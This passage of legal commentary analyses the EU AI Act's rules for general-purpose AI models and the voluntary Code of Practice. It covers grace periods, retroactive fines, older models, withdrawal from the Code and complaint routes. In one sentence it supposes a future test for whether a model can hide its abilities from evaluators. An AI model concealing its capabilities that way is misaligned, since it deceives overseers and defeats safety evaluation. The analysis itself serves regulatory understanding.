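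Consistency is the weakest point. The Commission could argue that a careful company would have read both pages, noticed the word "necessarily" on one of them, and realised that the AI Office had kept some discretion. The company could reply that the guidance on signing is about commitments and does not affect the separate promise about the Act. That reply is reasonable, but the remaining doubt would count against a signatory that had made little effort. The Commission might add that the promise was conditional on good faith, although under the text the AI Office "will consider" slow signatories to be acting in good faith, which sounds more like a presumption than a condition.

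Another difficulty is that the Commission formally approved its guidelines, but there is no sign that it did the same for the questions and answers. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its published guidelines on fines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A court might extend this rule to the questions and answers, but it would probably hold the Commission to them less strictly than to formal guidelines.

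The principle would not have stopped the Commission from changing its policy for the future. In *Italy v Council* (C-340/98), a case about sugar prices, the Court of Justice explained that businesses cannot expect the institutions to maintain a situation that they have discretion to alter. The Commission could, for example, have announced in March 2026 that it was ending its leniency. It would have been much harder for it to then blame signatories for what they had failed to do the previous autumn.

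A signatory that made a real effort during the first year could probably hold the Commission to its promise for that year. A company that signed and did nothing would have a weak argument, and no signatory can use the questions and answers to excuse its conduct after 2 August 2026.

### Can the Commission fine a company now for what it did then?

Signatories may rarely need the promise, because the Commission probably cannot fine any provider for an infringement that ended before 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider for an infringement that continued past that date, but should base the fine only on the later part. No EU court has yet applied these rules to Article 101.

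Article 49 of the Charter also rules out a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the conduct. Violating Article 53 or 55 of the AI Act was unlawful during the first year, but the Act provided no fine for it, so any fine for a violation in that year would be heavier than the penalty that applied.

The Commission could reply that Article 101 had been public since 2024, so every provider knew what its duties were and that fines were coming. It could also describe Article 101 as a procedural rule about its own powers. EU courts usually apply new procedural rules at once, including to older facts, but do not usually apply new substantive rules to the past, as the Court of Justice explained in *Salumi* (1981).

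Neither reply is strong. Article 101 is substantive because it sets the grounds for a fine and the maximum amount. Foreseeability helped the Commission in *Dansk Rørindustri*, where the Court let it apply a stricter method of calculating fines to a cartel that had operated before the Commission published the method. But the Commission could already fine cartels up to 10% of turnover when that cartel was active. Providers of general-purpose models knew in 2025 that fines would begin on a particular date, which is a reason to think they would not be fined for conduct that had ended by then.

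#### An infringement that ended in 2025

Suppose a signatory learned on 3 November 2025 that its new model had contributed to a fire that destroyed a warehouse. Measure 9.3 gave it 15 days, until 18 November, to send the AI Office an initial report. It sent the report on 15 December, with no good reason for the delay.

The company missed the Code's deadline by 27 days, and the delay was probably also "undue" under Article 55(1)(c). The infringement ended on 15 December 2025, when the AI Office received the report. The Commission would be within the five-year limitation period, but a fine would very likely be unlawful because Article 101 did not apply on any day of the infringement. This would be true whether or not the company had signed the Code.

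The Commission could still use the late report as evidence of negligence in a later case. If the company was late reporting another incident in October 2026, the Commission could cite the first delay to show that the company knew about the problem and had not fixed it. Any fine would be for the second delay only.

#### An infringement that continued past 2 August 2026

Now suppose a signatory released a model on 1 October 2025 without the technical documentation required by Article 53(1)(a). It kept the model on the market and finished the documentation on 15 October 2026. The Act requires providers to draw up the documentation and keep it up to date, so the company violated this duty continuously for more than a year.

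The Commission could fine the company for the period from 2 August to 15 October 2026. This would not be retroactive, because the company was still breaking the law after Article 101 began to apply and could have avoided the fine by finishing the documentation in the ten months it had before August.

It is harder to say whether the earlier ten months could increase the fine, since the Commission must consider how long an infringement lasted. The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a similar problem in *Rohlena v. the Czech Republic* (2015). Czech courts had convicted a man of abusing his wife over several years, under a continuing offence introduced partway through that period. The Court found no violation, because his earlier acts had also been punishable under the older law. The ban on retroactive penalties has the same meaning in the Charter as in the European Convention on Human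 Rights, so the judgment is a good guide.

The company's conduct before August 2026 was not punishable with a fine, so the reasoning in *Rohlena* would favour leaving it out of the duration. The Commission should therefore count about two and a half months instead of twelve and a half. It could still mention the earlier period as background, for example to show that the company had not just overlooked its documentation for a few weeks.

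The Commission's guidelines are consistent with this approach. From 2 August 2026, the Commission plans to fine providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". This wording is aimed at infringements continuing on that date, but the Commission does not expressly rule out fines for those that ended earlier.

#### Effects that outlast the conduct

Some cases will be harder to classify. Suppose a signatory's crawlers ignored robots.txt in December 2025 because its copyright policy did not cover the file. The company corrected the policy in March 2026 but still sells a model trained on the pages it collected. The better view is that the infringement ended in March, when the policy became adequate under Article 53(1)(c), and that only its effects have continued. The Commission might argue that the policy must also cover material collected earlier, in which case the infringement would still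 be continuing.

A failure to assess risks is more likely to count as a continuing infringement, because Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from the use of a model as well as from its development and release. A company that released a model in February 2026 without assessing its systemic risks, and still had not assessed them in September, could not claim that its infringement ended on the day of the release.

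### How the AI Office supervised companies that year

The AI Office had no formal powers, so it had to rely on talking to companies. The European Commission reports that it received information from providers and held technical compliance dialogues with them to improve how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. Providers had a duty to cooperate, but the Commission could not fine them for refusing.

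Lawyers describe the year in similar terms. Andreas Mätzler, whose company Prighter represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU and so dealt with the AI Office on their behalf, calls supervision until August 2026 "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His clients are only some of the providers, but *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, similarly describes the AI Office as spending the year supporting implementation. The Commission has not published the results of the dialogues, so it is difficult to judge how much companies changed in response.

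The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In a July 2025 interview for *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025), Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, thought the Commission might start sending requests in September 2025 and build a case, ready to open an investigation as soon as its powers began. By August 2026, the AI Office had spent a year learning how the companies worked, and it never promised to disregard what they had told it.

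The signatories also had their own forum, the Signatory Taskforce. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* that its members included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and that it would coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research. It first met on 30 January 2026, almost six months after the duties began to apply.

CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the Taskforce's fourth meeting, held by 17 July 2026. The AI Office discussed how information about real-world use of models could help companies monitor them after release and assess systemic risks. The meeting also covered transparency about web crawling and about the notices rightsholders use to reserve their works.

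Meetings to help signatories apply the Code consistently do not decide whether any of them has broken it. A signatory could not safely treat a friendly discussion at a meeting as approval of its practices, since a general conversation is unlikely to contain the precise assurance that the Court of Justice requires. Attending could even weaken a signatory's defence. If the AI Office had explained in July how it understood a measure, a signatory that attended would find it harder to claim in September that it had innocently misunderstood that measure.

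### Was it fair to companies that did not sign?

On 1 July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers signing EU code of practice to get grace period* on a presentation that offered signatories a grace period "due to delays and technical challenges". He later said in the interview with Jahangir that the Commission had first proposed it in private meetings with providers and admitted it only after press reports. In Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the legal scholar Gustavo Gil Gasiola describes the grace period as an effort to boost interest in the Code. MLex called it an "implicit bargain" that might have helped persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI to sign.

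Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, partners at the law firm William Fry, criticised the arrangement as a potential "two-tier system". They said in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI guide ‘leaves key questions unresolved’* (2025) that signatories had a year's protection from scrutiny even if they did not comply, while companies that refused to sign a supposedly voluntary code faced "immediate legal risk".

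The second half of this criticism overstates the difference. The Commission could not fine anybody in the first year, so the immediate risk to a non-signatory was small. In guidelines published a few days after the lawyers' comments, the Commission also recognised that companies might not be able to implement the Code's measures, or "alternative adequate measures", straight away, and invited any provider that expected difficulties to contact the AI Office. It promised particular consideration to companies that had never released a model with systemic risk, whether or not they signed the Code.

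The Commission's main justification for treating signatories differently is that the AI Office knows more about them. EU law allows different treatment of companies in different situations if there is an objective reason for it. The AI Office's greater knowledge is a good reason to send fewer questions to a signatory that has handed over its safety framework, but not to be patient with one that has only signed the Code, because the AI Office knows no more about that company than about a competitor that never signed.

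The criticism is therefore right about the promise not to reproach signatories for violating the Act. The Act applies to everyone, but a non-signatory working just as hard as a signatory to comply received no equivalent promise. The practical disadvantage is limited, though, if the Commission cannot fine either company for infringements that ended before August 2026. If both were still violating Article 53 after that date, the earlier leniency would not protect the signatory from a fine.

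## What is owed for models on the market before August 2025?

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 comply with the AI Act. The Commission takes a broad view of what counts as the same model, so a provider can keep updating an older model without losing the 2027 deadline. Signing the Code does not change that deadline, but it is less clear whether signatories have promised to apply their commitments to older models sooner.

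### Two extra years

Article 111(3) requires providers of these models to "take the necessary steps in order to comply" with the Act by 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus replaced paragraph 2 of Article 111 and added a paragraph 4, but the amended article on artificialintelligenceact.eu still has the same date in paragraph 3.

The extra time applies only to models that were on the market before August 2025, so a provider that has been selling models in the EU since 2023 must still comply immediately for each new model it releases.

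The phrase "take the necessary steps" suggests that providers should start work before the deadline, but the Act sets no interim targets. When the European Commission published the Code, it said the rules would become enforceable in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones. The Commission therefore cannot yet fine a provider that has done nothing about its older models. If the provider misses the 2027 deadline, any fine should cover only the period after it, for the same reasons that probably protect companies from fines for the first year.

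Some companies have published training-data summaries for older models before they were required to. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list kept by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, includes summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, small language models that Microsoft released in 2023.

### What if the old records are missing?

By August 2027, providers must have the same documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary for an older model as for a new one. If the model poses systemic risk, they must also meet the duties in Article 55. Documenting past work is the difficult part. For example, the summary template has fields for the names of the provider's crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A company that collected its data in 2021 may not have kept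 all these records.

The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that providers of older models do not have to retrain them, or make them "unlearn" particular data, where this is impossible for past actions, where some information about the training data is unavailable, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must clearly disclose and justify such cases in its copyright policy and its training-data summary. In its guidance on summaries, the Commission adds that the provider must first have made its "best efforts" to supply the information.

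Suppose a contractor scraped part of a model's training data in 2021, deleted its logs and later went out of business. The provider could state in its summary that it has no list of domains for that part of the data, explain why, and describe how it tried to reconstruct one. A provider that still had the logs, but didn't want to spend two weeks of an engineer's time on them, would have a much weaker excuse.

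The concession does not help with duties that don't depend on old records. A provider can test an older model for dangerous capabilities, report incidents and protect the weights without knowing which websites it scraped in 2021. The guidelines do not mention gaps in the technical documentation, which must also cover the training data. A sensible provider would explain those gaps there.

The Commission probably did not mean that a provider must retrain an older model whenever retraining is possible and the records are complete, though the concession might imply this if read literally. Article 53 does not mention retraining. Mitigating a systemic risk under Article 55 could call for further training, whatever the model's age.

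### When is an updated model still the same model?

The Act does not define when a modified model counts as a new one. Just before the rules took effect, Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) noted that the Act did not clearly address whether an older model could lose its extra time to comply if it was changed on or after 2 August 2025.

In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of the "large pre-training run". Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns general capabilities from a huge amount of data. Anything the provider does to the model after that run starts, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. The Commission also states that the August 2027 deadline covers older models throughout their lifecycle.

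Suppose a company pre-trained a base model in 2024 and released it in the EU in June 2025. In 2026 it trains the model further on computer code and releases the result under a new version number. The Commission considers this the same model that was released in June 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to comply.

Suppose the company starts a new pre-training run in January 2026 and releases the resulting model in September. This is a new model, even if it has a similar name and performs only slightly better. The duties and the Commission's power to fine both apply from the day of its release.

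Whether a model gets extra time under Article 111(3) depends on when it reached the market, not when it was pre-trained. A company that pre-trained a model in 2024 but released nothing based on it until September 2025 would get no extra time.

| What the company did | Is it an older model? | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained in 2024, released in June 2025, trained further in 2026 | Yes | By 2 August 2027 |
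| Pre-trained and released in 2026 | No | From release |
| Pre-trained in 2024, first released in September 2025 | No | From release |
| Substantially modified another company's older model and released the result in 2026 | No | From release |

#### When another company makes the changes

A different test applies to the last row of the table. A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

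Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that the original and modified versions of a model both get the extra time if both were on the market before 2 August 2025, and that neither does if both arrived later. An older model that another company modifies in 2026 is a harder case. Under the Commission's test, a large enough modification creates a new model, which does not get the extra time.

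Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and the modification takes 1.2 × 10^25, or 40% as much. The second company must comply as soon as it releases the modified model. Its documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary need only cover the modification. But the original model is above the threshold for systemic risk, so the Commission would presume that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, and the second company would also have to meet the duties in Article 55. It might have to assess the model's systemic risks before the original provider had to.

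If the original provider carried out exactly the same training, it could wait until August 2027.

#### Would a court accept the Commission's test?

This difference in treatment is the best reason to doubt the Commission's test, because further training by the original provider can change a model just as much as modification by another company. According to Recital 97 of the Act, companies may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but the Commission quotes it only when discussing changes by other companies. There it also cites general EU product guidance, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type.

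The test could also delay safety work. An older model might have been trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, and further training in 2026 could take it over. It might then be much more dangerous than it was in June 2025, yet on the Commission's reading its provider would not have to comply with Article 55 until August 2027.

The provider's best argument is the wording of Article 111. Under paragraph 2, high-risk AI systems that were on the market before the rules for them apply become subject to the Act if they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Paragraph 3 has no such condition for models. The legislators may have thought one unnecessary because models get only two extra years, whereas many older high-risk systems can stay outside the Act indefinitely if they don't change. But that explanation also helps the provider, since it suggests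 that the legislators were content for changed models to have the extra time too.

A court could still reject the Commission's reading, because the guidelines are not binding. Even then, the Commission would struggle to fine a provider for relying on the Commission's own published interpretation.

Some borderline cases remain. A company might restart large-scale training from an older model's weights, using as much new data as in the first run. The company could call this further development of the same model, but the Commission could reasonably call it a second pre-training run. Distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, is also difficult to classify. The guidelines list it among the techniques that blur the boundary between models, but do not make clear whether a distilled model counts as a new one.

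### What this means for companies that release often

Version numbers and release dates can be misleading under this test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties began, as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4, which had come out in May. AIAL counts it among 46 models that it believes should have a training-data summary but don't. If Anthropic made Opus 4.1 by training Opus 4 further, the Commission would treat it as an older model, with its summary not due until August 2027. If Opus 4.1 came from a new pre-training run, the summary is more than a year late.

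The same question arises for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises OpenAI for publishing no meaningful summary for the model. It assumes that a model released after 2 August is a new model. That is probably the natural assumption for a model with a new name, but under the lifecycle test the answer depends on which pre-training run GPT-5 came from. AIAL does not list GPT-5 among the models with summaries or among those missing one.

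OpenAI has been clearer about some later models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that the model, which reached the EU market on 11 December 2025, is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) contain the same statement. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to claim the August 2027 deadline for any of the three. Each summary also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so OpenAI is using the lifecycle idea to avoid writing a new summary for every update.

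If a provider trains a model on additional data that changes the summary's content, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether one release is based on another. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers did not know whether Luna was the base model for Sol, and planned to treat the two as separate models in future.

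A company that wants the later deadline should keep records of when each pre-training run began and which releases came from it, because the AI Office can ask for this information. It should also document any further training as it happens. In August 2027 it will have to account for its 2026 training data as well as the original data, and it could hardly argue that records from 2026 were unavailable when it had known about the duty for years.

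### Does signing the Code bring the date forward?

Signing the Code does not bring forward the August 2027 legal deadline for older models. Article 111(3) applies equally to signatories and other providers, and a voluntary promise cannot change when a duty under the Act begins to apply. But a signatory might still have promised to apply its commitments to those models earlier.

The European Commission does not say what signatories owe for models on the market before August 2025, either in its guidance on signing or in its guidelines. In the signing guidance, it allows signatories time to implement the Code but does not mention older models. When it announced the signing process, the Commission described a signature only as a signal of a company's "intent to adhere" to the Code. The exact terms of the form a company signed could also matter in a dispute.

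What signatories owe for these models probably varies between commitments. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarises Measure 1.1 of the Transparency chapter as a promise to prepare documentation before placing a model on the EU market. A model released in June 2025 was on the market before the Code existed. A signatory could not have kept the promise for that model, so it makes little sense to read the promise as covering it. This reading also fits the commitment's stated purpose of fulfilling the documentation duties in Article 53, which are not yet due for older models.

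The guidelines offer some further support, since the European Commission states in them that commitments under a code become relevant to assessing compliance only when the duties begin to apply. That statement concerns 2 August 2025, but the same logic fits the 2 August 2027 date for older models.

Some promises concern a company's general conduct rather than a particular model. For example, signatories commit to making their web crawlers follow robots.txt. A signatory whose crawler ignored robots.txt in December 2026 would struggle to excuse itself by saying that it only wanted the pages to update an older model. It would have broken its commitment, even if its copyright duty for that model did not apply until August 2027.

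Signing the Code could also be read as a broader promise that covers older models. A voluntary code is meant to let companies do more than the law requires, and a signatory that wanted to exclude its older models could have said so publicly. The AI Office might reasonably expect a company that says it follows the Code to apply it to a model that millions of people still use. But this would mean inferring a demanding commitment from silence, and it would make signing less attractive to the companies with the most older models.

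If signatories did promise to cover older models early, breaking that promise would have little legal effect before August 2027. For example, the Commission could not fine a signatory under Article 53 for still having no documentation for its June 2025 model, because compliance is not due until then. The AI Office might trust the company less and look more closely at its newer models, particularly if the same team documents them all. The gap would be useful evidence against the company only if it also affected a newer model or remained after the deadline.

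## What happens when a signatory withdraws?

A signatory that leaves the Code keeps all its duties under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's guidance on signing, a signatory may withdraw "at any time". The guidance includes no notice period and no requirement to give reasons. The Signatory Form could still set its own conditions, so a company should reread the form it signed before leaving.

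The phrase "intent to adhere" in the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) is consistent with signatories being free to withdraw. Since someone who can bind the company should sign the form, it would be sensible for someone equally senior to withdraw the signature in a clearly dated written notice.

Withdrawal should affect only future commitments. A company that missed a deadline in the Code before withdrawing has still broken that commitment, but commitments that were not yet due fall away. Long-running commitments probably end too, such as the one in Measure 1.1 to keep earlier versions of a model's documentation for ten years. A former signatory could then delete those versions without breaking a commitment. This would be very unwise if the AI Office was already asking about the model, because providers have a duty under the Act to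 cooperate with the Commission and a judge would question why the files had been deleted.

The company also loses the right to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and from then on must show that it complies by alternative adequate means. It should still be able to rely on the Code for the period when it was following the Code's commitments.

A company might withdraw its signature but keep following every measure. It could argue that it still adheres to the Code, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) refer to adherence rather than signatures. The Commission seems to expect a signature, though, and would probably ask the company to report its measures like any other non-signatory. This would be a small burden because the company could describe what it was already doing.

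Withdrawing from the Code does not end an investigation. Under Article 6 of its Implementing Regulation, the European Commission closes proceedings if it finds no grounds for a fine, and leaving a voluntary code does not remove any grounds. A company that leaves also remains bound by any commitment made binding under Article 93(3) of the AI Act, because that commitment rests on a Commission decision.

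### The costs of being outside the Code

A former signatory takes on the same extra work as any other provider outside the Code. It reports its measures to the AI Office, explains them, for instance through a gap analysis, and probably answers more requests for information and model access. According to the European Commission's guidance on signing, those requests may come at any point in a model's lifecycle and may cover changes to the model. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that complying by alternative means is "much less straightforward", because the Commission would probably have to inquire more and the provider would have to argue that its methods were adequate.

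The AI Office makes extra requests to companies outside the Code mainly because it knows less about them. It knows more about a company that has just left than about one that never signed, since it may already have the former signatory's safety framework and Model Reports. But that knowledge will go out of date as the company releases new models and stops sending documents automatically. If the company also provides too little information in response to formal requests, the Commission can evaluate its models under Article 92.

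It is hard to tell how much more scrutiny a company would face after withdrawing, because signatories also receive formal requests and the Commission has not published figures that would show the difference. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission sent its first requests to leading developers in August 2026, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the whole Code, and both have had to answer questions.

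### A breach in September, an exit in October

Suppose a signatory released a model with systemic risk in early 2026. On 1 September the company learns that the model contributed to a patient's death, because a hospital tool built on the model recommended the wrong dose of a drug. Under Measure 9.3 of the Safety and Security chapter, the company has ten days to send the AI Office an initial report. It takes 24 days, without a good excuse, and then withdraws from the Code.

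| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The company learns of the model's involvement | The ten days in Measure 9.3 begin |
| 11 September | The deadline passes without a report | The company has broken its commitment |
| 25 September | The company sends its initial report | The delay ends, for both the Code and Article 55(1)(c) |
| 12 October | The company withdraws from the Code | Its commitments end for the future |
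| 16 November | The AI Office requests information under Article 91 | The company must answer, and the five-year limitation period restarts |

The company must still answer the November request after leaving the Code, because the request is based on the Act. The Commission could fine the company, like any other provider, for ignoring the request or giving a misleading answer.

The Commission can still use everything it received before 12 October, including the late report and the company's safety framework. It can also ask for existing internal documents, such as emails showing why the report was late, if it needs them to assess compliance with the Act. Some of these documents may exist only because the company had signed the Code. For example, the company finished a framework assessment in August that lists its lapses. The Commission can request that assessment, even though the company no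 longer has to write another.

The missed deadline carries the same weight as evidence in November as it did in September. The Commission must still prove that a 24-day delay was "undue" under Article 55(1)(c), and it can still argue that the company had promised to report a death within ten days and gave no reason for taking longer. Although officials would no doubt notice the timing of the withdrawal, the Commission should not treat the withdrawal itself as a sign of guilt, because it has told signatories that they may leave at any time.

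Suppose that, after withdrawing, the company learns of a second death on 20 November and reports it 12 days later, on 2 December. The company has not broken a commitment, because it no longer has one. The Commission could still cite the ten-day limit as a benchmark for what is feasible, as it could against a provider that had never signed. A former signatory would find the benchmark slightly harder to dispute because it had once accepted it.

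#### Does the old signature count when the Commission sets a fine?

A company's earlier signature probably still counts if the infringement took place while it was a signatory. Article 101(1), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to consider commitments "made" in codes of practice, with no exception for companies that have since withdrawn. The past tense slightly supports the company's case. It would also be odd if a company that had kept its commitments for a year lost all credit for that year by leaving.

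In the example, the company would get little credit. The Commission treats commitments as a possible mitigating factor only if the company implemented them, and this company broke the one that mattered most. It might get some credit if it had followed related measures, such as quickly investigating the cause of the death and adding a safeguard.

If the company commits an infringement after 12 October, its old signature should have almost no effect on the fine. The company could still argue, as any provider can, that good safety practices made the infringement less serious. The Commission should not increase the company's fine for leaving the Code, since that would penalise it for using an option the Commission had offered.

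### Leaving one chapter

The European Commission allows companies to opt out of whole chapters of the Code, but its guidance does not cover whether a signatory can drop one chapter after signing all three. The Commission has no obvious reason to refuse, since the company could withdraw completely and then sign the other two.

Opt-outs were controversial before companies signed. AI developers had asked to be able to pick and choose, PYMNTS reported, while many people in the creative industries feared that signatories would abandon the Copyright chapter. That has mostly not happened, since xAI is the only company on the European Commission's list that signed a single chapter. (Companies such as Meta avoided the Copyright chapter by not signing anything.)

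xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter. It has therefore promised to report a death within ten days, but has not promised to answer requests from companies that build on its models within 14 days, or to make its crawlers follow robots.txt. It still has to meet its duties under Article 53, but by methods of its own. If its crawlers ignored robots.txt, the Commission would have no broken commitment to cite and would have to argue directly that xAI's policy failed to identify and respect rightsholders' reservations.

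The company now operates as SpaceXAI, according to Sina's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026). Changing its name does not cancel its signature. If a different legal entity were now the provider of its Grok models, the AI Office might reasonably ask that entity to sign a new form.

Sina also reported that SpaceXAI would start adding invisible watermarks to Grok's text on 7 November 2026 to comply with the AI Act. The rules on marking AI-generated content are in Article 50 of the Act, and the European Commission has a separate code of practice for them, so the watermarks do not mean that the company has accepted the Transparency chapter.

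The effect of leaving a chapter depends on which of the Act's duties apply to the provider. A provider with no systemic-risk models loses little by leaving the Safety and Security chapter, because Article 55 does not apply to it. A leading developer that left the same chapter would have to justify its own approach to some of the most open-ended duties in the Act, such as assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

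### Refusing to sign an updated Code

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by about July 2027. The European Commission will invite signatories to sign any update, but has not explained what happens if a signatory declines.

A company that does not sign the new version should not be bound by the commitments that version adds. The effect of its earlier signature is less certain. The Commission could treat the company as still committed to the 2025 text, or it could decide that the update replaced that text and that the company is now outside the Code.

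The first reading is better, at least for a while. The Commission and the AI Board assessed the 2025 text as adequate, and nothing in the Act makes that assessment lapse when a newer version appears. A company that had organised its safety work around the 2025 text could also fairly complain if it suddenly lost the right to rely on it. But the Commission could reassess the old text and find it inadequate, for example because it did not cover a new kind of risk. The company would then need alternative adequate means of compliance, as if it had withdrawn.

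Even if the old version remained valid, following it would become weaker evidence of compliance over time. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods, and those methods change quickly. Suppose an update in 2027 added a test for whether a model can hide its abilities from evaluators. A company that stayed with the 2025 text and skipped the test would have kept its commitments, but the Commission could argue that its evaluation no longer met the Act's standard. The Commission could make the same argument against a company that had never signed either version.

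The AI Office can also issue guidance on the existing Code without requiring new signatures. A signatory that dislikes the guidance can argue for a different reading of its commitments or withdraw from the Code.

### Has anyone left?

No company appears to have announced its withdrawal as of early December 2026. The public list has become shorter since August 2025, but this does not prove that the companies no longer on it withdrew. They may have closed, merged, stopped developing models or stopped agreeing to be listed, since the Commission lists only signatories that consent. A signatory that never agreed to be listed could withdraw without outsiders noticing.

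The largest signatories have stayed. At the end of July, two days before the Commission's power to fine began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had publicly explained how its safety, security and transparency work fitted the Code. A company that regretted signing would have had a good reason to leave then.

### Does free exit make the commitments weak?

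Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time, which makes their commitments look weak, especially when keeping them becomes expensive. Suppose a signatory concludes that a new model's risks are unacceptable under its own framework. Measure 4.2 would stop it from releasing the model, but it could withdraw from the Code and release the model the next day without breaking a commitment.

A company that withdraws after calling its systemic risks unacceptable gains almost nothing, because Article 55(1)(b) still requires it to mitigate them. The Commission could request the document in which the company made that assessment, and it would be very strong evidence of an intentional infringement. Withdrawing also gains a company almost nothing wherever else a commitment closely follows a duty in the Act.

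Withdrawal frees a provider from the Code's commitments that go further than the Act. It no longer has to send the AI Office its safety framework within five business days, give independent external evaluators free access or decide which executive oversees systemic risk. The Commission can get some of the same information through requests and its own evaluations, but it has to know what to ask for, and each request takes staff and time.

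The AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three nonprofits and several co-signatories urged EU leaders to enforce both the Act and the Code fully, and to build the capacity to check providers' claims, because the most demanding obligations rest on the companies' own declarations. The Commission cannot enforce the Code against a company that has left it, but it could use that capacity to check any provider's compliance with the Act.

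Being able to leave may also give large signatories some bargaining power. The AI Office wants the leading developers to stay in the Code, so it might avoid a strict interpretation or a demanding update that could drive them away. There is no public evidence that this has happened. If several of them left together, the Code would become less useful as a benchmark, because the Commission could no longer say that most of the industry had accepted it. The Commission also could not easily replace the Code with the binding common rules mentioned in Article 56(9), because a code is not necessarily inadequate just because companies have abandoned it.

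Fewer companies would sign the voluntary code if it were harder to leave. Where a company must not be free to drop a commitment, the EU can already make that commitment binding under Article 93(3), but only if the company offers it first.

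## Can anyone other than the Commission act on a broken commitment?

Only the Commission can fine a company under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Others can report a broken commitment to the Commission, and some can go to a national court instead, mainly under consumer law or a contract that mentions the Code. How national courts would treat the Code is unsettled. The closest guidance from the Court of Justice comes from a case about a Spanish code for banks.

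### Reporting a breach

| Route | Who can use it | Is a broken commitment enough? | What the person can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 89(2) | Companies that build AI systems on the model | No, they must allege an infringement | A chance to comment before the Commission closes any proceedings their complaint started |
| AI Act Complaint Tool | Anyone | No, and it excludes Articles 53 to 55 | Nothing for complaints about model providers' duties |
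| AI Act Whistleblower Tool | People who work with the provider | Not clearly | Anonymity and updates on the report |
| Qualified alert | The scientific panel | No, the panel must suspect a risk | The Commission may investigate |
| Complaint to the signatory | Rightsholders and their representatives | Yes, under the Copyright chapter | A response within a reasonable time |

Companies that build on a model, known as downstream providers, are the only outsiders with a formal right to complain to the Commission about the model's provider. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to identify themselves and explain why they qualify. Under the text in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* (2024), they must also describe the facts and name the provisions concerned. The company that waited 20 days for information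 about its supplier's model would therefore allege a violation of Article 53(1)(b) and cite the Code's 14-day limit as evidence that the reply was late.

The complaint does not oblige the Commission to open a case, and if it never opens one, the complainant has no right to comment. The Commission's Implementing Regulation gives only the provider under investigation access to the file. The complainant would not receive any of the fine either. At best, the Commission might make the provider supply the missing information.

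Complaining also carries a commercial risk. The Commission promises to keep complaints confidential, but the provider can see the file when it exercises its rights of defence (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, 2026). A small company might hesitate to accuse the supplier its product depends on.

The public has no equivalent channel. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* covers only AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. Article 85 is broader and lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about an infringement of the Act, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. But national authorities cannot enforce the rules on models. They can only ask the Commission to use its powers, and only when their own work requires it. If a signatory's crawler ignored robots.txt and copied a novelist's website,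 the novelist could still write to the AI Office, but the Act would not require the Office to investigate.

#### Insiders and scientists

Some breaches, such as a failure to put anyone in charge of systemic risk, are visible only from inside a company. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider report "harmful practices or other violations" and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The Commission launched it at the end of November 2025 for employees, contractors, shareholders and managers, among others (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

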